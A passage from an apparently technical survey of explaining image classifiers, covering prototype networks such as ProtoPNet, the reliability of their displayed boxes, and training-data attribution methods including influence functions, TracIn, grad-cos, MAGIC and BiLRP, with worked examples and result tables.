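Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. They fix the final-layer weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. They also add two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The cluster cost pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the separation cost pushes all the image's cells away from the prototypes of other classes.

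At this point a prototype is just a list of numbers that need not correspond to any photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell from the training images of its class:

p ← the cell z that minimises ‖z − p‖, over all cells of all training images of the class

CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs per species, so each prototype moves to the nearest of roughly 1,500 cells. The third stage adjusts only the final weights, using a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero. The network then relies less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

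Projection changes the prototypes and could therefore change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. But with 10 prototypes per class, the guarantee requires a gap of almost 14 points, more than twice what the woodpecker's head added. Measured accuracy is a better guide to how much the method hurts performance. The table compares ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that have the same convolutional layers and were trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird.

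| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, and summing the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised it to 84.8%. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets reached only 73% to 76%.

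### What projection does and does not establish

After projection, the vector used to compute the score is the representation of a known training patch. If the woodpecker's head adds 6.5 points, those points come from a comparison with one cell of one identifiable photograph. The class score is the exact sum of such amounts, so each is a contribution in the sense used here, not just a match.

Every training image of the species helped position the prototype before projection, so the network did not necessarily learn the feature from the photograph that supplied the final vector. That photograph was only the closest to the prototype. Without it in the training set, the prototype would probably have ended up in much the same place and taken its vector from another woodpecker's head. The removal effect of the displayed photograph could therefore be close to zero.

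The convolutional layers determine what the numbers in a cell stand for. They started from filters pretrained on ImageNet and were then trained on all the bird photographs. As with the patch search, a feature may therefore come from the pretraining photographs, which cannot become prototypes.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, list several later networks that omit projection, usually because accuracy is higher without it. The prototypes in these networks remain free vectors with no link to a known patch, so a training patch displayed beside one is again only a match.

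### Patches that look alike to the network but not to a person

The explanation also relies on the network's similarity scores matching what people see as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with two experiments on CUB-200. In one, they took a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head, and added noise computed to move the best match elsewhere, such as to the stomach. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. In tests on 200 correctly classified photographs, the noise moved the match for at least one of the five most similar prototypes in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

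Training on images with such noise reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. Most users will never encounter noise designed to mislead the network, though, and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to it too.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half the species. This is more worrying because the same difference could arise by accident when photographs come from different sources. The resulting ResNet-18 network classified 80.2% of test images correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. In the examples shown, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression, although the compressed and uncompressed images looked almost the same to a person.

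The network had learned compression as a shortcut, but a user would have seen only one bird's head next to another. The boxes were in sensible places but didn't show which property the network was comparing. Compressing random training images largely removed the problem, and accuracy was then 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the original.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tests which property matters by changing an image's hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation and measuring how much its similarity to a prototype changes. One prototype, for example, depends more on hue than on shape. The method can only test properties chosen in advance, and compression is not among the five.

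### The box and the pixels behind the cell

To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7×7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The box is only a convention, since each cell in the grid also depends on pixels outside it. The pixels that can affect a cell are called its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that in most of the networks used for this work, the average receptive field is the whole photograph. The smallest average, in VGG19, is about 70% of it.

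A cell's receptive field can include pixels that hardly influence it, so the field's size doesn't show how wrong the box is. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the influence of the pixels outside the box by altering only those pixels, in the way that most reduced the similarity to the best-matching prototype. In ProtoPNet, this similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Because the changes were chosen to reduce the similarity, the figures show how much the surroundings can matter but don't measure their effect in an ordinary photograph.

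In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) instead deleted the pixels that the display marks as most important, up to 2% of the image. They also tested ProtoTree, a variant that replaces the final linear layer with a decision tree. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, deleting the marked pixels left 98% of the similarity intact on average, so the display had mostly marked pixels that contributed little to the similarity.

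Xu-Darme and colleagues then repeated the test with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues developed for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that* (2021). PRP passes the similarity score backwards through the layers to the pixels, giving each unit a share according to how much it added to the next layer. Deleting the pixels marked by PRP left 77% of ProtoTree's similarity. For ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50, deleting PRP-marked pixels covering less than 2% of the image removed over 80% of the similarity. So although a cell can depend on the whole photograph, it may depend mainly on a small part of it, and that part may lie outside the box.

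The wrong box can mislead a user about whether a network has learned a shortcut. In the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background, with almost no overlap with the bird. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) did, so the display created most of the apparent background shortcut.

Gautam and colleagues found the opposite error. Many of the horse photographs in their training set had a photographer's watermark in a lower corner. ProtoPNet's heatmap for one horse prototype covered both the grass and the text in that corner, while PRP singled out the text. The researchers had hoped to delete the prototypes that had picked up the watermark, but the watermark had affected most of the prototypes. They recommend grouping the training images by their PRP maps and retraining without the group that has the watermark.

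### Redrawing the box or retraining the network

PRP changes only what the user sees, not the network. It is a saliency method, so it needs testing like any other. The deletion results support it, but on cropped bird photographs it was only slightly better than the standard display, and with VGG19 a simpler method based on averaged gradients did better.

Sacha and colleagues change the training instead. They pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the region of high similarity blacked out, and penalise any difference between the similarity maps from the two passes. They also cover random rectangles in half the training images. The table shows results for four networks on CUB-200 when the pixels outside the box are altered. Among these networks, TesNet measures similarity by something other than distance, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes.

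| Network | Fall in similarity, before and after the repair | Accuracy on altered images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7%, 1.7% | 68.2%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4%, 0.1% | 75.8%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2%, 8.4% | 76.0%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5%, 1.7% | 70.4%, 78.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used these same measurements to pick the best of nine versions of the repair for each network. Much of the gain came from the random rectangles, which on their own reduced ProtoPNet's figure to 5.0%. Using only the rectangles also avoids the extra pass through the network, which lengthens training by about 40%.

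Only PixPNet, the network by Carmichael and colleagues, guarantees that nothing outside the displayed region can affect the corresponding cell. They restrict the receptive field by design and calculate exactly which pixels each cell can depend on. They report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks. The guarantee covers where the evidence is, but a user still has to work out whether the network is comparing colour, shape or compression.

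### The same problem in ordinary networks

The box problem also occurs in networks without prototypes. Kenny and colleagues search an ordinary network for a matching cell, then draw a box on both the test image and the training image by scaling up each cell's position in the grid. Two boxes that both show grass could therefore come from cells that mostly represent the animals standing next to it.

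Their superpixel algorithm avoids this error because only the segment passes through the network. For the cell search, a method like PRP could trace the similarity between the two cells back to pixels in both images. Deleting those pixels would show whether the match depends on them.

### Prototype networks of 2025 and 2026

Recent networks keep much of the original design. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still takes the best match over all cells and projects each prototype onto the nearest training patch of its class. *Beyond L₂* (2026), which covers various prototype networks, also describes prototypes as patches from training images.

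*OPAL* (2026) describes two methods that address some of the criticisms. LucidPPN separates colour from shape, which partly shows what the network compares, but it needs a second model to find the parts. EPIC rearranges the final-layer channels of a trained network to obtain prototypes without changing its predictions. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the prototypes explain a network that was trained without them.

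The method for drawing the box has changed less. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checks its prototypes against regions marked by people and finds that the best-matching cell usually falls inside the correct region. But it locates each cell by interpolation, as the original display did, so the check does not show which pixels produced the match.

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) replaces the box with prototypes made of sets of vectors, which can match scattered, irregular areas such as horns and facial markings. The prototypes use the tokens of a vision transformer, which are its counterpart to cells. Each token can draw on the whole image, so the highlighted tokens raise the same doubt as a box. The transformer was trained earlier without labels and then frozen, so its features cannot have come from the gazelle photographs.

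## Measuring which training image, and which part of it, moved the prediction

The patch search and the prototype networks compare representations but don't measure the effect of removing a training image. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this effect, measured as a change in the test loss, as the natural ground truth for attribution. But computing it for every image is rarely practical. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if one training run took five minutes, retraining without each image in turn would take almost six months. Testing every pair of images would take 1.25 billion runs.

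Most methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which take a fraction of a second to compute.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang use the influence function, a technique from statistics, to estimate how the trained parameters would shift if a training image were weighted very slightly more or less in the loss, rather than deleted.

Write θ for the network's parameters and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training images. Let g_train be the gradient of the loss on one training image, and g_test the gradient of the loss on the test image. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of R is zero. Now add ε times the loss of the training image to R. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient must be zero again. The move changes the gradient of R from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which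 records how the gradient changes as each parameter moves. This gives

HΔ + ε g_train ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_train

Deleting the image corresponds to ε = −1/n. The resulting change in the test loss is approximately g_test · Δ, or

(1/n) g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

If this number is positive, the test loss would rise without the image, so the image helped. Koh and Liang describe the H⁻¹ term as the "resistance" of the other training images. If moving the parameters in some direction hardly changes the loss on those images, they offer little resistance, and deleting the image moves the parameters a long way in that direction.

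The formula measures a slope at the point where the image has its full weight and extends it in a straight line to zero weight. The ridge regression from the first section shows when this is safe. Only the example at (0, 2) carries information about x₂, the penalty λ is 1, and the test point is (0, 1). Applying the formula to one, two and ten copies of the example gives these values:

| Copies of the example | Actual fall in the prediction after removing one | Fall estimated by the influence function |
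|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 |

The estimate is close with ten copies of the example but five times too small with one. This is because H still includes the curvature that the example itself supplies, and removing the example also removes that curvature. So in this model, the influence function is least accurate when a training example is the only source of a feature, which is also when the example matters most.

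In a deep network, the Hessian is also too large to store. A ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹ g_test with products of H and a vector, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this once for each test image, and the score of any training image is then a single dot product.

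The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition, so H may not have a usable inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H.

### Adding up the steps of training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, propose a method, TracIn, that needs neither the Hessian nor a minimum. It follows the test loss during training. A training step on one image with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η g_train, which lowers the test loss by about η g_test · g_train. TracIn adds this up over all the steps that used the image:

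TracIn = sum of η g_test · g_train over the steps that used the training image

The method computes both gradients using the parameters at each step. If a step uses a batch of b images, each image's contribution is its own product divided by b. In tests on a small MNIST network, the estimated change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

If each training step uses one image and the loss changes are measured exactly instead of estimated, the scores of all the training images add up to the total fall in test loss over training. A TracIn score is therefore closer to a contribution than to a removal effect, although it is a share of a fall in loss and not of a class score. The score includes only the immediate effect of each step that uses the image. If an early zebra photograph shapes a filter that helps the network learn more from later photographs, the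 zebra photograph's score leaves out that later benefit.

Computing gradients at every step would require replaying the whole training run, so in practice TracIn uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. The estimates also depend on which checkpoints are used. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

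Using checkpoints also removes the effect of the order in which the network saw the images. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), two identical training images get the same score from checkpoints but almost certainly different scores from the step-by-step version. Equal scores are a better guide to what a typical training run would do, but a user asking how one particular network came to detect stripes also needs to know the effect of the order.

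Many researchers use only the last checkpoint, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports. Apart from the learning rate, the score is then just g_test · g_train, known as grad-dot. It is also what remains of the influence function after dropping the Hessian and the factor 1/n. Grad-cos goes one step further and divides by the lengths of the two gradients:

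grad-cos = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖)

It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on whether the two images would push the parameters in the same direction.

TRAK, a method from 2023, reduces the computation needed to compare gradients. According to *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), it computes the gradients of all training and test images in several models and stores a short random projection of each. A random projection multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to get a much shorter one, while roughly preserving dot products. *MAGIC* also describes EK-FAC, which works similarly but uses more computation to approximate the Hessian.

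### Why odd images get high scores

For the weights of the final layer, the gradient product splits into two simple factors. Suppose the network gives class k a probability of p_k, and let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The error for class k is e_k = p_k − y_k. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class k is e_k times the latent vector f. Multiplying the gradients of two images and summing over all classes gives, leaving out the bias,

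g_test · g_train = (e_test · e_train) × (f_test · f_train)

The first factor depends on how wrong the network is about each image and in what way, and the second measures how similar the images' latent vectors are. Koh and Liang give the two-class version, with the Hessian between the latent vectors.

The zebra example shows how much the errors matter. The zebra weights are still 1 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, and a second class, antelope, has weights of −1 for stripes and 1.5 for grass. The test image has the latent vector (1, 1), and the network correctly classifies it as a zebra, with 73% probability. The table compares two training images, both labelled "zebra".

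| | Typical zebra | Antelope with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Probability of "zebra" | 95% | 12% |
| e_test · e_train | 0.026 | 0.474 |
| f_test · f_train | 3 | 2 |
| Grad-dot | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Grad-cos | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The mislabelled antelope has no stripes, but its grad-dot score is twelve times that of the typical zebra because the network's prediction for it is so wrong. Raw scores therefore tend to be higher for mislabelled and unusual images. This isn't necessarily a fault, since such images do have a large effect on the weights. In Koh and Liang's classifier of dogs and fish, the training image classified with the least confidence was a photograph of both animals, and a tiny change to it flipped several predictions.

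Grad-cos puts the typical zebra first. With two classes, the errors of any two images point in the same or opposite directions, so their cosine is always 1 or −1. Grad-cos for the final layer is then the cosine between the latent vectors, with a minus sign if the labels differ. With more classes, Grad-cos also compares which classes the network confuses, but the size of the error still cancels out, so a training image the network has fitted almost perfectly can score as high as one it is still learning from.

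Bacha and George consider this an advantage. When they tried influence functions, the top training images were often outliers, while grad-cos returned images that looked like the test image. They show that grad-cos gives nearly the same ranking as a heavily damped version of RelatIF, a 2020 method that penalises images that affect every prediction by dividing each image's influence by the size of the parameter change it causes. They cite a 2021 comparison by Hanawa and colleagues in which grad-cos did best on three tests, including whether the returned examples share the test image's class and subclass.

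These are good reasons to show grad-cos examples to a person, but they don't establish that the examples moved the prediction. Koh and Liang estimated that some images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish, and a test that rewards images of the same class would penalise a method for finding them. Koh and Liang also tested the formula with each part removed, using a linear classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the errors of the training images, the formula overestimated the influence of many images. Without the Hessian, it rated every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognising a 7, although many were harmful.

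Grad-dot at the last checkpoint has the opposite weakness, since it can underrate typical images. A typical zebra image has a small error by then, but it may have had a large error early in training, and the network may have learned a lot from it at that point.

The usual test with mislabelled images also depends on the size of the error. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a network and scored each training image against itself. TracIn recovered more than 80% of the changed labels in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and the representer method each recovered less than half. But they used only the final layer, where an image's score against itself is the squared length of its error times the squared length of its latent vector, so badly fitted images are bound to rank high. The result is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it is weak evidence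 that TracIn can find the images that moved the prediction for a different image.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

A more direct test is to delete images, retrain the model and compare the results with the estimates. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They retrained this network from its finished parameters instead of starting again.

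*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated this kind of test on larger networks. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates put the images in the right order and 0 means no relationship. Each value covers the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

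| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The estimates generally got worse as the networks got deeper, and varied between test images. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical loss, the ResNet-50 correlation was 0.09. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

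The ImageNet result is partly due to a problem with using retraining as the reference. Basu and colleagues retrained for two extra passes over the data after deleting each image. When they ran the two extra passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test images still fell by 0.679. The effect of deleting one image among more than a million is very hard to detect against a shift of that size.

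In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted training images and retrained networks from their original random parameters. For five networks on MNIST, the rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects of removal were between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting those effects. Each correlation is uncertain because Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random images per network, but all five were close to zero.

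They trace the mismatch mainly to three differences between the estimate and retraining. A network retrained from scratch can end up in a different minimum, while the influence function describes only the area around the current one. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their current values. If the original training stopped early, retraining from its final parameters also measures the effect of training for longer. The straight-line approximation and the inexact handling of the Hessian mattered much less.

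Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is the change in test loss when someone adjusts the finished network to fit one training image less well while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training set close to what they were. On the same five networks, the ordinary correlation between these changes and the influence estimates was between 0.81 and 0.99. The estimates are useful for finding training images that affect the network as it stands, but a user still can't tell from them whether the network would have learned to use stripes without a certain photograph.

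MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, comes much closer. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the images, so that only the training data can change the result. It then computes the exact influence function by working backwards through the training run:

1. Compute how the test loss depends on the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step, and compute how the weight of each image in that batch affected the test loss through that step.
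3. Compute how the test loss depends on the parameters before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each image's effects over all the steps.

Because step 3 follows every change through the rest of training, MAGIC includes the indirect effects that TracIn leaves out.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. A researcher trains networks on many random subsets of the training data, predicts each network's output by adding up the attribution scores of the images in its subset, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. For a ResNet-9 trained each time on CIFAR-10 without a random 1% of the images, MAGIC's predictions had an average correlation of 0.96 with the actual test losses. The earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25.

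Part of this gap comes from fixing the randomness, since the earlier methods are designed to predict an average over many training runs. Fixing it is the right choice for questions about one particular network. A more important limitation is that MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from the full training set. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, and the ridge regression suggests that it could badly underestimate the effect of an image that is the only source of a feature. This error would barely affect the score, because any given image is missing from only about one subset in a hundred.

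MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as pretraining, but the method then cannot trace anything the network learned in those steps. Each test image also takes three to five times as much computation as a training run, which is manageable for one puzzling prediction but a lot for thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by estimating the scores for all training images and many predictions from a limited number of backward passes through training.

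### From a training image to its pixels

Bacha and George's training feature attribution breaks a training image's attribution score down by region. It works like a saliency map, but it explains that score in terms of the training image's pixels.

They use grad-cos as the score and differentiate it with respect to each pixel of the training image:

map = ∂ grad-cos(training image, test image) / ∂ (pixels of the training image)

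A large value means that a small change to the pixel would noticeably change how well the two gradients align. These derivatives can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person, so the raw map is noisy. Bacha and George therefore average the maps from several copies of the training image, each with random noise added. For most of their examples they used 50 copies, with noise equal to 10% of the pixel range.

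Koh and Liang took a similar derivative in 2017, using the influence function instead of grad-cos. They used it mainly for attacks, altering training images imperceptibly to make the network misclassify a chosen test image. For 57% of the test predictions they tried, changing one of the 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish was enough to flip the prediction.

Koh and Liang note that the derivative can identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction, so Bacha and George are not quite right when they write that the earlier paper did not recognise the derivative's value for explanation. Koh and Liang use it this way on hospital records, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had returned to hospital, and the model made mistakes on many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the influence function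 picked out the four children, and the derivative showed that the variable marking a patient as a child accounted for much of their influence. Bacha and George advance the idea by using it to make maps of images.

They illustrate the aim with the same ridge regression, where the calculation is exact. The informative training example, (0, 2), has the label 2. For a test point at (0, 3), the model predicts 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. The prediction is a sum with one term for each feature of each training example:

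term = label × value of the feature × sensitivity of the prediction to that feature

For the second feature of the informative example, this is 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is the whole prediction. The first feature contributes nothing in any training example, because the sensitivity to it is zero at the test point. The second feature contributes nothing in the other training examples, because its value there is zero.

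In the regression, each term multiplies a feature's value by its sensitivity, and the terms add up to the prediction. A grad-cos image map shows only sensitivity. Its values don't add up to the score or the prediction, so the map doesn't divide a contribution between regions. Because it shows only sensitivity, the map can be empty even for a perfect match. If the training image is identical to the test image and has the same label, grad-cos is already at its maximum of 1, so tiny changes to the pixels have no first-order effect.

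In the examples Bacha and George show, the maps pick out sensible regions. One training photograph contains a person and a dog. The map highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog. A second photograph, with a cat and a person, gives a similar result.

This shows that the map depends on the test image, but it may depend only on the image's class. An ordinary saliency map of the training photograph could also highlight the dog for the class "dog" and the person for the class "person". A stronger test would use two test images of dogs that the network recognises by different features, such as an ear and a spotted coat, and check whether the highlighted region moves.

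The method can also explain mistakes, by starting with the training images whose gradients point most strongly in the opposite direction. When the network labelled a sheep as a dog, the two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog. In a separate experiment, Bacha and George planted a coloured patch in the training images as a shortcut, and the maps highlighted the patch.

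Bacha and George also computed maps for the cells of feature maps instead of pixels. The highlighted object stayed much the same through most of a ResNet-18, but in the last convolutional layer the map spread over more of the image. With a vision transformer, the pixel maps had a blocky pattern that followed the 16×16 patches the network divides an image into.

### Testing the highlighted pixels

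To test the maps quantitatively, Bacha and George trained a small convolutional network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 held-out images with the highest grad-cos scores, which gave 1,000 pairs. They then kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen image, filled in the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. If the map is right, this step should lower the loss on the test image more than a step with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

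| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, random pixels | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 (−0.147 to −0.059) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
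| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 (−0.096 to −0.013) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better at every level up to 60%. At 70% there was no significant difference, which is reasonable because the two selections overlap heavily at that level. The intervals treat all 1,000 pairs as independent, but each test image appears in 20 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

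The size of the gap is harder to interpret. At 20%, about half of it comes from the random pixels making the test loss worse. Randomly scattered pixels on a plain background look nothing like a photograph, while the highest-scoring pixels may form connected patches that preserve part of an object. Random patches of a similar shape would be a fairer comparison. Comparing against pixels chosen by an ordinary saliency map of the same image would also help show whether the map being tested adds anything specific to the test image.

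The training step also lowered the test loss less with any selection of pixels than with the whole image. Keeping the best 60% of pixels lowered it by 0.086, compared with 0.218 for the intact image. Some of this difference probably comes from the artificial fill, but the replaced pixels may have been useful too.

The main limitation is that the network had never trained on the images in this test. The experiment takes one more training step from a finished network, although Bacha and George describe it as masking training images and retraining. It therefore measures how a region would change the network next, which may differ from the region's effect during training. Pruthi and colleagues make the same distinction for TracIn, writing that it is valid to score an image from outside the training set as long as one remembers that the image had no effect on training.

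A high grad-cos score, like a match, cannot establish where a network learned a feature. Testing whether the maps record past learning would require covering the highlighted regions in real training images and then retraining, the same kind of experiment that the patch search still needs. MAGIC's backward pass may offer a way to test this with less compute, because it can in principle differentiate the test loss with respect to any choice made before training, including the pixels of a training image.

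## Dividing one score between regions of both images

The dot product of two latent vectors can be divided exactly between regions. It is also a factor in the representer formula, so dividing it divides a training image's contribution too. Bacha and George's maps don't divide the grad-cos score between regions.

### Pairing every cell with every cell

If a latent vector is the mean of n cells, the dot product of two latent vectors is a sum over all pairs of cells. Write c₁ to cₙ for the cells of the test image and c′₁ to c′ₙ for those of the training image:

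f · f′ = (c₁ + … + cₙ) · (c′₁ + … + c′ₙ) / n² = sum of (cᵢ · c′ⱼ) / n² over all i and j

The test image from the first section has the cells (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), where the first number is the response to stripes and the second is the response to grass. Suppose a training photograph has stripes across its top half and neither feature below, so its cells are (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The latent vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 0), and their dot product is 2. The table shows how this score is divided between the 16 pairs of cells, one from each image.

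| Test cell | Training (4, 0) | Training (4, 0) | Training (0, 0) | Training (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs contribute 1 each, and both match stripes in the test image with stripes in the training image. The grass in the test image adds nothing because the training image has no grass. A ResNet has 49 cells per image, so there are 2,401 pairs.

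The largest term in such a table may not come from the closest match. When paired with the striped test cell at (4, 0), a training cell at (8, 0) would add 2, while an exact copy adds only 1. Kenny and colleagues' patch search would choose the copy.

### Carrying the pairs down to the pixels

The cell pairs have the same weakness as any box drawn around a cell, because each cell depends on pixels outside its square. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) proposes BiLRP, which divides the score further, among pairs of pixels. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is also the basis of Gautam and colleagues' prototype heatmaps.

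LRP passes a score down through the layers, and each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they added to it. Suppose a unit has the value 1.5 because one input added 2 and another subtracted 0.5. In the simplest version of LRP, the inputs receive 2 and −0.5. Over many layers, these opposing amounts can grow and make the map noisy. Eberle and colleagues therefore use a setting, γ, that gives positive weights more influence. With γ = 1, the inputs receive about 1.71 and −0.21, which still add up to 1.5.

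BiLRP applies this to every number in the two latent vectors. Let r(m, i) be the amount that LRP assigns to pixel i of the test image when it starts from the m-th latent number, and let r′(m, j) be the same for pixel j of the training image. The score of the pixel pair is

R(i, j) = r(1, i) r′(1, j) + r(2, i) r′(2, j) + … + r(d, i) r′(d, j)

If a network has no biases and uses ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero, these scores add up exactly to the dot product. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes the usual display, which puts the two images side by side and joins the paired regions with lines of varying strength.

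Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, until it made almost no errors, and checked whether the explanation linked the digits that matched. BiLRP was closer to the correct links than three simpler methods. A small positive γ worked best, while γ = 0 produced false negative links.

They then applied BiLRP to pairs of photographs, using a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. In one pair, BiLRP attributed the similarity to a small white calf at the side of one photograph, although the expected match was between two large animals. In another, it linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. When they compared video frames of a golfer's swing, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass. A user who saw only a high similarity score might have concluded that the network recognised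 the golfer in different poses.

In these experiments, Eberle and colleagues took the dot product of two complete feature maps without averaging the cells first. This pairs each cell only with the cell at the same position in the other image. In the worked example, it would match the stripes at the top left and ignore the training image's stripes at the top right. A similarity computed from averaged cells depends less on position, so these results may not fully apply to it.

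BiLRP also requires a lot of computation because it runs LRP twice for every latent number. At 128×128 pixels, the VGG-16 feature map has 8,192 numbers, so one pair of photographs would need 16,384 runs. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since applied BiLRP to networks that compare texts. A related method replaces LRP with integrated Jacobians, the kind of sum that SimplEx uses.

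BiLRP explains why a network represents two images similarly, and neither image has to come from the training set. Converting this similarity into a training image's contribution requires a coefficient for that image.

### Giving each training image a coefficient

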